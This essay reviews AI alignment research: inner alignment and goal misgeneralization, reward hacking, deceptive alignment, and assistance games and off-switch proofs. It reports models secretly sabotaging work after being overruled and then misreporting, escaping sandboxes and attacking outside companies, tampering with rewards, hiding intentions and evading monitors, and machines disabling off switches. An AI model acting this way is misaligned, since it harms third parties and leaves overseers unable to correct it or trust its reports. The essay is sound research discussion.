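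Lynch and colleagues also describe a failure that neither side would expect. They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the role of a research assistant whose managers had overruled its ethical objections to an experiment on another AI model. In 11 of 20 runs, it secretly interfered with the work, in one case reporting that everything had gone normally. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and Gemini often remarked that it might be in a test, so these numbers don't predict its behavior in a real laboratory. But the model acted on something resembling a moral concern and used it as a reason to deceive the people in charge. Mitchell may be right that values come with intelligence, but those values could still lead a machine to disobey.

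### Brakes, and whether newer models need them less

LeCun could fairly say that the testers had removed the safeguards. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, and that its new monitors would reliably block such conduct. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure was a lack of monitoring. But LeCun's argument assumes that competent people will not forget the safeguards. Anthropic's partner built the faulty exercises, and Anthropic ran them and did not discover a January incident until August. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded it that the targets were simulated.

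Results from newer models partly support the skeptics. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while its successors Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. In replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, the still newer Opus 5.5 made no attacks. They think part of this improvement may come from the model suspecting it is being tested, which generally makes it hold back. If so, the results are weaker evidence of how it would behave when it didn't suspect a test.

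The trend is not uniform. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often than two of its predecessors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. That counts against Brooks and Mitchell, who would expect a more capable model to behave better. Anthropic's improvement fits LeCun's view better than theirs, because the company tentatively attributes it to changes in training. To support Brooks and Mitchell, the gap between what models say and what they do would have to close as models became more capable, without training aimed at closing it.

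LeCun's position would be stronger with evidence that corrections carry over to situations nobody had prepared for, including ones where the model sees no sign of a test. A fall in detected cheating would not be enough, because METR warned that punishing models for the cheating that monitors catch can teach them to cheat in ways that monitors miss. Records of models' actual work would be more convincing than simulations. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, and found no other incident as serious as the four. This suggests such incidents had been rare, but only 9.2 million transcripts showed possible signs of internet access, and in most of the others a model could not have attacked a real company even if it had tried.

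## Do trained systems pursue the objective they are given?

Russell and LeCun disagreed about whether people could correct a wrong objective in time, but both assumed that a machine pursues the objective its designers give it. That is true of a program written to compare routes, but a trained system may learn a goal that differs from its training objective, because nobody writes the learned goal directly.

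Rohin Shah raised this problem in his review of *Human Compatible*. He agreed with much of the book, but thought it gave the impression that machines would be safe if they optimized the right objective, at least when one machine serves one person. He argued that this depends on how people build powerful AI. Russell expected that it would take several conceptual breakthroughs, for example in language and common sense. Shah could imagine powerful systems coming from learning alone, in which case the goals they learned would be a separate problem from choosing the right objective. So far AI has developed more as Shah imagined, since the leading models are large networks trained on text and then with reinforcement learning.

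### A wrong reward and a wrong lesson

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), published four months before Russell's book, distinguishes what people optimize a system to do from what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. A bottle cap keeps water in because somebody designed it to, but the cap has no goal. Many neural networks are like the cap. Others might search through possible plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the network. Training would have produced that objective only because it worked well in the training environments.

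Suppose designers want a robot to find the door in a maze. Every door in its training mazes is red, and they carelessly award a point for touching anything red. In a new maze with a blue door and a red fire extinguisher, the robot goes to the extinguisher and collects its point, because the designers wrote the wrong reward.

Now suppose they write the right reward, a point for reaching a door. If the doors are the only red things in the training mazes, rewarding doors and rewarding red things give the same points every time, so the robot may still learn to look for red things. If it does, it will go to the red extinguisher again in the new maze and get no points.

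The robot does the same thing in both cases, but the designers can tell from its score which mistake they made. The CoastRunners boat scored well while behaving badly, so its reward was wrong. A robot that has learned the wrong lesson from the right reward scores badly as soon as circumstances change. Its designers need to show it some blue doors, because rewriting the reward cannot help. Hubinger and colleagues call the gap between what designers want and the training objective the *outer alignment* problem, and the gap between the training objective and the learned goal the *inner alignment* problem.

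Humans are the usual example of an inner gap. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but people don't much care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offered this only as an analogy and did not expect it to hold up under intense scrutiny.

Hubinger and colleagues were particularly concerned about a system that learns a different goal and also understands the training objective. Such a system could satisfy the objective during training to keep its own goal from being changed, then stop once that risk had passed. This is Bostrom's treacherous turn, but Hubinger and colleagues also explain how the hidden goal could arise without anyone putting it there. Learned goals are also central to Richard Ngo's 2020 essay *AGI Safety from First Principles*. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann,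 2022) later argued that, without substantial effort to prevent it, systems trained like the most capable models of the time could learn to act deceptively for higher reward and to pursue goals that people would find very undesirable.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) presents what it describes as the first experimental demonstrations of the problem. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and nothing else earned any, so the reward was exactly what the designers wanted.

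During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. It still dodged enemies skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The score alone could have hidden this. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study that repeated the experiment, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent, because a player running through a level often hits the coin by accident. The first agent kept going when it missed the coin, and its slightly higher score may show only that it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

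Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right. They made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases in which the agent reached it, the agent ran straight through, which suggests it had learned to move right. But the critic, the part of the same system that estimates how much reward to expect, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates.

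In another game, an agent was rewarded for opening chests, which required keys. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, though half of them were useless. Like the machine that stood still holding its key, it had learned to treat a means as an end, but nobody had rewarded this agent for holding keys.

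In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior in testing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level could then find coins anywhere. In a similar experiment with cheese in a maze, however, the agent kept heading for the corner where the cheese usually was until the researchers had spread the cheese over quite a large area.

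Designers can use this remedy only if they know what to vary. The coin's position is an obvious candidate once somebody has watched the agent run past it, but in a complicated task many things accompany success, and designers may not think of the one the system has learned to pursue. An agent that pursues the wrong goal in a video game is also very different from a machine that resists its makers. The experiments show that a skilled agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, but Langosco and colleagues point out that the experiments do not show a system searching for plans with an objective of its own.

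### Whether reward becomes the goal

The machine in Ord's chapter resists people to get as much reward as possible. Alex Turner thinks that training is unlikely to produce such a machine. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he gives the example of someone eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal. Those thoughts are mostly about things other than reward, such as the pizza shop being nearby or the fun of seeing everyone.

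Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. Training strengthens whatever led the robot to do this, which is mostly recognizing trash and picking it up. The robot may later discover what the button does, but its training has not strengthened decisions aimed at getting the button pressed. Turner therefore sees no reason why the robot would try to seize the button.

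Turner argues that selecting systems that earn a lot of reward doesn't necessarily produce one that pursues reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If the exit is the only red object in the maze, a robot that pursues red things earns as much reward as one that pursues reward itself.

Turner's argument weakens Ord's premise more than his conclusion. A robot that cares about trash still has a reason to interfere with its makers, because further training could change what it cares about. In a footnote to the essay, Quintin Pope says the AI would probably want control of the button to prevent such a change.

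Turner was mainly discussing agents that have no information about reward when training begins, and wrote that he had not yet analyzed reinforcement learning applied to a language model. The difference could be important because a language model may have been trained on text about reinforcement learning before it receives any reward. If it chooses an answer by predicting what the grader (the program or model that scores its work) will score highly, and the answer does score highly, training makes it more likely to choose answers that way again.

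Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found evidence that this happens. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied versions of o3 saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They trained two copies of the model on invented documents, written to look like news articles and academic papers, because a model told directly what the grader rewards might disbelieve it or recognize a test. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and leaders at OpenAI who want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.

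Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and the task turned out to be impossible without it. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the late stage, the model's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader would reward, even when it believed the company's leaders wanted the opposite. Before any of the invented documents, the late version had broken the promise at about the 87 percent rate shown in the table. Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in choices of coding style, which had no moral stakes, though it was stronger on some tests than others.

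These results don't refute Turner. By his definition, a reward optimizer would reliably choose reward over doing the task when it could have only one, and the experiment did not give the models that choice. The models may also have sought the grader's approval only as a means to something else. But they had learned to respond to what a judge wanted, which the designers of CoinRun didn't have to worry about their agents learning.

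It also makes the CoinRun remedy less useful. Moving the coin works because an agent that only runs right starts to lose points. A model that works out what the grader rewards can earn full marks in every new training environment, but so can a model that pursues what its designers intended, so adding environments may not distinguish them. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that even with a perfect grader, the first kind of model could go wrong when nobody is grading it.

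### Knowing about ethics and caring about it

Ord changed his account of the difficulty of aligning AI with human values in his 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. The game-playing systems he had in mind when he wrote the book had no information about human values, and it was unclear how anyone could teach them. Language models had since been trained on about a trillion words, including novels and textbooks. Ord thought this text probably included more academic ethics than he had read. He said the challenge was now "making them care", rather than giving them enough information about ethics.

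This undermines much of the middle of Ord's chapter in *The Precipice*, which depends on human values being hard to infer from behavior. The drone in his example could learn only from what its pilot had shown it, but a drone controlled by a language model would already have learned that people dislike being hit by drones. Ord's prediction of "only a flawed copy" of human values now looks too pessimistic as a claim about what machines can learn about those values.

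The argument in the rest of the chapter depends only on the possibility that a machine doesn't care, however much it knows. In 2020 that possibility was part of Ord's answer to one group of skeptics, but after his revision it is the main problem. Ord thought the shift to language models had mixed effects on the risk.

Training a model on human writing also exposes it to a lot of bad behavior. In early 2023 Microsoft released a search chatbot that threatened to take revenge on a journalist for a negative story. Ord thought the chatbot was simulating a character who makes threats and wasn't really trying to get revenge. Microsoft had presumably not rewarded it for threatening people. Behavior like this came from what the model had learned, not from taking a badly written objective literally.

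### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute focus on learned goals in a later popular book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). They argue that engineers grow modern AI rather than craft it, and so don't get the goals they train for. They mainly compare this to evolution. People evolved a taste for sugar because sweet food supplied energy, and now they manufacture sweeteners that supply almost none. Someone who knew only what evolution was selecting for could hardly have predicted sucralose. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent machine's wants to be just as unpredictable, and think that hardly any of the things it might want would be best satisfied by a world with people in it.

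In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that disaster comes from an objective that leaves something out, and he hopes to prevent it by designing machines differently. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a perfect objective would not prevent disaster, because engineers have no reliable way to get it into the machine. They therefore want governments to stop the development of superintelligence.

Critics can reply that evolution is a poor model for engineering. Developers can test a system in unusual conditions, look inside it and train it again, whereas evolution involved no test of how its creatures would behave in a world with supermarkets. The 2 percent of levels with a moved coin is a small example. Developers also start with models that have human concepts to learn goals from, while our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that evolution could attach a desire to. And a machine whose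 goals differ somewhat from people's would not necessarily kill everyone. The difference would have to be serious, and the machine would have to become powerful enough to act on it before anyone noticed and fixed the problem.

These replies undermine the near-certainty in the book's title. The reply about testing is less reassuring, though, because Højmark and colleagues found that a model's good behavior can depend on what it believes a grader rewards. When it does, passing more tests is weak evidence that the model has a good goal. Still, their late-stage model broke promises to finish coding tasks, which is a recognizable fault, very different from the alien desires that Yudkowsky and Soares predict.

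### When the reward teaches cheating

Even if the learned goal is what matters, designers still have reason to worry about wrong rewards, because rewards shape learned goals. A study that Anthropic published in November 2025 suggests that a faulty reward can affect much more than the task it was written for. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and trained it on real programming tasks. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* adds that Anthropic had used these tasks in developing Claude.

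The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do these things. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, notes that further training on human feedback removed the bad behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A company that tested only the chats would have concluded that it had solved the problem.

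According to The Decoder's headline, strict instructions not to cheat during training made sabotage and lying more likely. Telling the model that cheating was okay, a method called *inoculation prompting*, worked better. If a model is told not to cheat and earns a reward by cheating anyway, training may strengthen disobedience along with cheating. A model that has permission to cheat earns the same reward without disobeying. Rogero cautions that researchers don't understand well why the method works and have found gaps in it.

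If that explanation is right, the same reward for the same cheating can produce different goals, depending on how the model interprets what it is doing. This fits Turner's view, that reward strengthens whatever led to it, better than the picture of a machine that reads its objective and follows it exactly.

Anthropic researchers, including Hubinger, followed this with a larger experiment, described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright et al., 2026). They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. They think a normal training run could plausibly look like this if the company had not put significant effort into preventing reward hacking.

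The resulting model, which Qi and colleagues call Hacker-Opus, did far more than cheat on its training tasks. In simulated security exercises, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside companies to get an answer key, in one case after describing the target as real. It would also tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on making bioweapons because it predicted that this would satisfy a grader. The model before this training never made an unauthorized attack, so they tentatively suggest that reward hacking in training contributed to the real incidents of 2026.

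When no grader was visible and misconduct would have earned nothing, Hacker-Opus appeared aligned. The researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or earn reward beyond its current task. Its goal was much narrower than that of the system in Ord's takeover scenario, which gathers resources for years. But it was hard to identify as dangerous through ordinary tests of its behavior, and it attacked third parties even though its goal was limited to one task.

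Højmark and colleagues found a similar effect in models that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat. After this training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted its coding style toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, up from 33. The effect was much smaller in Kimi K2.5, which had apparently not learned to cheat as thoroughly.

Companies still make such mistakes in ordinary training. Rogero describes how OpenAI tried to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, but the reward model accidentally gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and other creatures. Several versions of ChatGPT then kept mentioning goblins. More seriously, OpenAI's models exploited one of the company's internal systems for over two months during training before a crash revealed the problem. Such training could reinforce cheating, because successful cheating can raise a model's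 scores.

It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Of three comparisons in Rogero's survey, two found that they generally do, each with an exception for one company's models, and the third found that they cheat less. But Rogero reports that the cheating has become more sophisticated, going from simple tricks to coordinated attacks on other companies. This sophistication is closer to Russell's concern than the frequency of cheating is, because a more capable system's failures can be worse even if they are rare.

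### How much of the diagnosis survives

Russell, Ord and Christian were right that people keep writing objectives that leave something out, and that skilled systems exploit the omission. Anthropic's experiments make this more worrying than the CoastRunners boat did, which learned one trick in one game, because Hacker-Opus also cheated in situations where its designers had never rewarded cheating.

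Russell's account is weakest where it treats the written objective as the machine's goal. The robot in his coffee example tries to fetch coffee because somebody told it to. A trained model may instead pursue something that accompanied success in training, or the approval of whoever is judging it. Correcting the reward is still worthwhile, since a faulty one can make the learned goal much worse, but it does not guarantee that the machine has learned the right goal.

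This also complicates Russell's proposed solution, a machine that defers to people because it is uncertain what they want. Engineers who train a machine to have that uncertainty face the same difficulty as the designers of CoinRun, and could end up with a machine that defers only when it predicts that deference will earn a high score.

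## Would a machine that is unsure of its objective be safe?

Russell's coffee robot disables its off switch because it has no doubt that coffee is what matters. A robot that was unsure what its owner wanted would have a reason to leave the switch alone, since an owner who reaches for it probably knows something the robot doesn't. In *Human Compatible*, Russell turns this observation into three principles that would replace the standard model of fixed objectives:

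1. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. At first, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its information about them comes, in the end, from human behavior.

Russell uses "preferences" and "behavior" broadly. Preferences cover everything a person cares about in the whole future. Behavior includes requests, commands, permissions, things people choose not to do, and the institutions they have built.

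### The assistance game

An *assistance game* is a mathematical model of the three principles. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who developed it with Russell and others, described it on the podcast AXRP (2021) as a game in which a person and an AI system share a goal, but only the person knows what it is. The system has to learn the goal by interacting with the person.

On each turn both players receive the same reward,

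*R*(*s*, *h*, *r*; *θ*),

where *s* is the situation, *h* and *r* are what the human and the robot do, and *θ* stands for what the human wants. If the robot is a programming assistant, for example, *θ* might be a set of tests that the finished program should pass. The robot gives every possible *θ* a probability and revises these probabilities after each thing the human does. Both players try to make the expected total reward as large as possible.

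A robot can share a human's reward without trying to get the same things for itself. As Rohin Shah points out, the reward can increase when the human drinks coffee without increasing when the robot does.

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches a person who acts as if the machine weren't there. In an assistance game, the person can deliberately teach the machine, and the machine can ask questions and start helping before it has finished learning. The standard model is the extreme case in which the machine knows *θ* from the start.

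### Asking before booking a hotel

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the simplest assistance game, in which the machine can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off.

Russell's example in *Human Compatible* is an assistant, Robbie, that is considering an expensive hotel for its owner, Harriet. Robbie thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to Harriet, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, the midpoint of the range, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Robbie asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that the value is positive, in which case it averages 30 and Harriet agrees. Otherwise she refuses and the result is 0. Asking is therefore worth

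0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

The extra 8 points are the losses that Harriet's refusals prevent (0.4 × 20). Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their colleagues proved that, in general, waiting is the machine's best choice if the person always decides correctly and the machine thinks its plan might be good or bad.

People don't always decide correctly. Say Harriet makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the hotel is good or bad for her. Asking is then worth

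18(1 − *e*) − 8*e* = 18 − 26*e*.

The value of asking falls below 10, the value of booking at once, when Harriet's error rate *e* passes 8/26, or about 31 percent. If she tossed a coin, asking would be worth only 5, because her answer would reveal nothing about what she wanted. Likewise, a machine has no reason to leave itself exposed to an off switch that lightning might trip, because lightning reveals nothing about what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also studied a less harmful pattern of error, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error.

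The advantage of asking disappears when Robbie is sure that the value is positive. If it thinks the range is 0 to 60, booking is worth 30 and asking is worth 30(1 − *e*), which is less than 30 unless Harriet never makes mistakes. This calculation uses only Robbie's beliefs, so the result is the same whether they are right or wrong. Certainty is sometimes justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But if Robbie is sure and mistaken, it will also act without giving Harriet a chance to stop it.

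Mere confidence can have the same effect. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, changes the range to −10 to +90. Booking is now worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5 − 41*e*, so an error rate of just over 1.2 percent is enough to make Robbie book without asking. At 2 percent, Robbie might as well ignore the answer, too. About 15.5 percent of Harriet's refusals would be mistakes, so after a refusal the booking would still be worth roughly

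0.155 × 45 − 0.845 × 5 ≈ 2.8.

An error rate of 2 percent is plausible, since people misspeak, lie and deceive themselves about what they want. A bad hotel is a small loss, but Neth applies the same reasoning to one of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange.

Designers can't solve this by making the machine doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches its evidence. Extra doubt makes it more deferential but less helpful, and the loss is greater when it has more options.

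### When the machine's beliefs are wrong

An off switch matters most when something has gone wrong with the machine, and that may include its beliefs about what people want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, was the original name for assistance games). A machine chooses between a safe act worth 1 point and a risky act worth 2 points to half of all people and −50 to the rest. It is supposed to learn which kind of person it serves. But in one machine out of ten, a programmer has written a plus sign instead of a minus sign, which turns −50 into +54.

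The faulty machine takes the risky act whatever the person tells it. Learning more about the person doesn't help, because the machine calculates that both kinds of people gain from the act. The person loses 50 points in 5 percent of cases, an average loss of 2.5 points, which is more than the game can ever award. Adding an off switch changes nothing if the machine can decide whether to obey it, because the machine assigns a higher value to continuing than to stopping.

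If engineers instead wire the machine to stop when told, the person can order the safe act and switch off any machine that disobeys. The game is then worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 points. Even this fails if the machine can find a course of action that gives nobody a chance to press the switch. Carey concludes that an off switch should depend on as few assumptions as possible, for example by relying on one small module that engineers have checked rather than on the machine having correct beliefs about human values.

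Yudkowsky's objection, in *Problem of fully updated deference*, concerns a machine that has nothing left to learn. People might tell a machine to let them shut it down because they know something about its true goal that it doesn't. Yudkowsky answers that the machine would do better to watch people until it has learned all it can and then carry on without them. After years of studying Harriet, Robbie may have narrowed the value of a hotel to between 8 and 12. It then has no more reason to ask than the coffee robot has. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged a similar gap in their own model. If a machine can learn about its objective in other ways, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide.

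Scott Alexander wrote about the dispute in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). CHAI is Russell's center at Berkeley. Alexander imagined an AI that plans to cover the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color and is unsure only about the color. This machine is uncertain about human preferences, as the second principle requires, but not about the more important question of whether to make the paperclips at all.

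Shah replies that Carey's and Yudkowsky's objections are serious only if the machine's beliefs are wrong. A machine that has correctly learned everything about human preferences will have learned that people don't want to die. It may no longer defer to people, but it should act well. Shah thinks the objections would be worrying if designers couldn't even give the machine reasonable starting beliefs, but he calls it a strong claim that they couldn't.

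Russell's answer is that the machine should never give any hypothesis about human preferences a probability of zero. Suppose a machine gives one chance in a million to the hypothesis that people dislike having their planet covered in paperclips. Three independent observations, each 100 times more likely if the hypothesis is true, raise it to about one chance in two. If the machine had started at zero, no number of observations would have raised the probability. Since nobody can list every hypothesis in advance, Russell suggests that the machine start with simple ones and add more when the simple ones explain people's behavior poorly.

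Shah thinks this could work in principle but may take too much computation. Carey expects that engineers would have to use shortcuts, each of which could contain mistakes. Russell's rule protects against a missing hypothesis but not against misread evidence. If Robbie wrongly believes that Harriet's refusals are mostly slips of the tongue, it can learn little from a thousand of them, even if the truth is among its hypotheses. So the rule is a better response to Yudkowsky's objection than to Carey's, because the sign error Carey describes could as easily be in the part of the program that interprets what people say.

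Neth's more general point about Russell's hope for provably beneficial machines is that a proof that machines always defer needs strong assumptions, such as that they read people's preferences perfectly, and real machines may not satisfy them. A proof from weaker assumptions would cover more machines but show much less. Russell wanted to spare designers from having to write a correct objective, but they may instead have to give the machine correct starting beliefs, which could be just as hard.

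*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes an approach closer to Carey's. A corrigible machine is one that lets people correct it or switch it off. The paper proves that no machine maximizing a single reward can meet all five standard requirements for corrigibility in every situation, if the situations include chances to switch itself off and to rewrite its own reward. It proposes several rewards in strict order, so that the machine considers its task only after the safety rewards have ruled out some of its options. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, and that the case for needing them rests on assumptions nobody has yet properly defended.

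### Reading preferences from mistakes

The third principle requires the machine to infer people's preferences from their behavior. Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumed people always act sensibly would conclude that the player wanted to lose. To avoid this mistake, the machine needs to know how people think and where their thinking fails.

More data about a chess player's moves would not settle what the player wants, because someone who wants to win and plays badly may make the same moves as someone who wants to lose and plays well. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that inferring both a person's goals and their rationality from behavior requires assumptions about values. Most of these assumptions are easy to accept, such as that chess players want to win, but they are harder to choose for someone who smokes or stays in an unhappy job.

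People also act within plans that an observer can't see. When Shah was writing his review of Russell's book, he wasn't comparing that with becoming a firefighter, so the fact that he kept writing doesn't show which of the two he would prefer. Requests can also imply beliefs that the person doesn't state. Someone who asks a robot for coffee probably believes there is a reasonably priced café nearby. If there isn't one, the robot should come back and ask rather than walk hundreds of miles.

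The text that language models learn from makes some of this easier, but it can't supply an answer that doesn't exist. *The Specification Trap* (2025) takes up the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values have no common measure. If Berlin was right, a person choosing between freedom and security, for example, may have no exact rate at which they would trade one for the other. The assistance game assumes that *θ* exists but is hidden, so the machine would then be looking for something that isn't there. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) responds by reworking the game to allow for incomplete preferences, in which a person neither ranks one of two options above the other nor considers them equal.

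### Preferences that change

Preferences also change with experience. Russell asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022, the person they will be in 2035, or some average of the two. Someone might want to save for retirement in 2022 and wish in 2035 that they had traveled.

Worse, the machine can cause the change in preferences itself. Suppose that Robbie could talk Harriet into liking hotels, raising the value of every booking by 40 points. A booking would then be worth between 0 and 100 points instead of between −40 and +60. The average would be 50, far more than the 18 points Robbie gets by asking. If Robbie counts the preferences Harriet ends up with, it scores higher by persuading her before it books. Russell criticizes social media feeds for changing people's preferences in this way, but the same problem can arise in a machine that follows his three principles.

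If Robbie counted only the preferences Harriet had at the start, it would work against her whenever she learned something and changed her mind. A possible solution, which Shah reports from the book, is for the machine to learn which kinds of preference change people approve of. For example, someone may be glad that a friend led them to like opera but angry that an app led them to like gambling. This would help, although a machine that can change what people want might also be able to change which kinds of preference change they approve of.

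### Loyal machines and other people

An assistance game includes only one of the world's roughly eight billion people. Russell rejects the idea of a machine that is loyal only to its owner. If Harriet, the owner, cares nothing for other people, her machine Robbie may steal for her or do things that are legal but unpleasant. If she is running late for a meeting with Ivan, Robbie might make him even later. Russell doubts that laws would prevent this, because a clever machine would find the loopholes.

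Nobody would buy a machine that cared about everyone equally, because it would leave Harriet's laundry to help people in Somalia, who need help more. Russell suggests that Robbie should care about everyone but somewhat more about Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid.

In *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that any extra weight on Harriet could bring back the behavior Russell wanted to avoid. Suppose each customer in a checkout line needs two minutes. If Robbie gets Harriet in ahead of three people, she saves six minutes and they lose two each, also six in total. With equal weights it makes no difference whether she cuts in, but with any extra weight on Harriet, Robbie should move her ahead.

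A commenter on the review suggested that a machine could give more weight to harming people than to failing to help them. Robbie might count the minutes it takes from strangers at double their value and ignore minutes it could have given them. It would then not interfere with the line unless it gave Harriet's interests more than twice the weight of the others'. This resembles ordinary morality, but somebody has to tell the machine what already belongs to whom, including places in a line.

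Hanson's more important criticism is that Russell pictures a world in which only Harriet has an advanced robot. If nearly everyone has one, he argues, the other robots will notice cheating and act together to discourage it, so cheating need be no more common than it is among clever human servants. Shah similarly thought that social penalties might keep pace with AI, depending on whether AI makes it easier to break norms or to catch offenders. Hanson's reply is convincing about lines at the checkout, where the victims are present and can complain, but less so about people who can't afford a robot, or about harms too small or too well hidden for anyone to notice.

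### What researchers have built and proved since

Russell's hotel example assumes that Harriet knows everything relevant to her decision. Russell and others dropped this assumption in later work. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an AI that has code for deleting some files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the AI knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

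| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, a person with version 1 should refuse, because the code is worth −1 on average to them. A person with version 2 should agree, because it is worth +2. The average result is 1. But suppose the AI runs version 1 code without asking and asks only about version 2 code. The result is then

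(3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

The AI therefore does best by sometimes bypassing a person who is perfectly rational and whose interests it shares. If it could tell the person everything it knew, it could always defer and do just as well. But Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, makes the AI defer less often. In the file example, deferring less benefits the person because the AI's beliefs are correct. However, an observer who sees an AI skip a question may not be able to tell whether it knew better or was wrong.

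For years researchers had solved only tiny assistance games, typically with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a much larger one in the building game Minecraft. A person starts building a house from a plan, and the assistant has to help without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ arrangements of blocks. Both players gain a point when either of them places or removes a block correctly, and lose a point when either does so incorrectly.

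A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to do almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues, again including Russell, separated guessing the plan from deciding what to do. Their program, an extension of the game-playing AlphaZero, predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, then searches for helpful moves. They trained it with a simulated person based on recordings of five people building houses.

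With this simulated person, the assistant built about 26 percent of the house and reduced the person's work from 245 actions to 179. An assistant that had learned by imitating a human expert built 3 percent. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human helper. The new assistant also accepted correction. After it built a wall too high, a player broke one or two of the extra blocks and it removed the rest.

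This is the best evidence so far that assistance games can work outside toy problems. But the experiment did not test Carey's objection, because the assistant had no off switch and could always represent the arrangement its users wanted. In one of the failed attempts, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. They noted that this could be dangerous because the assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

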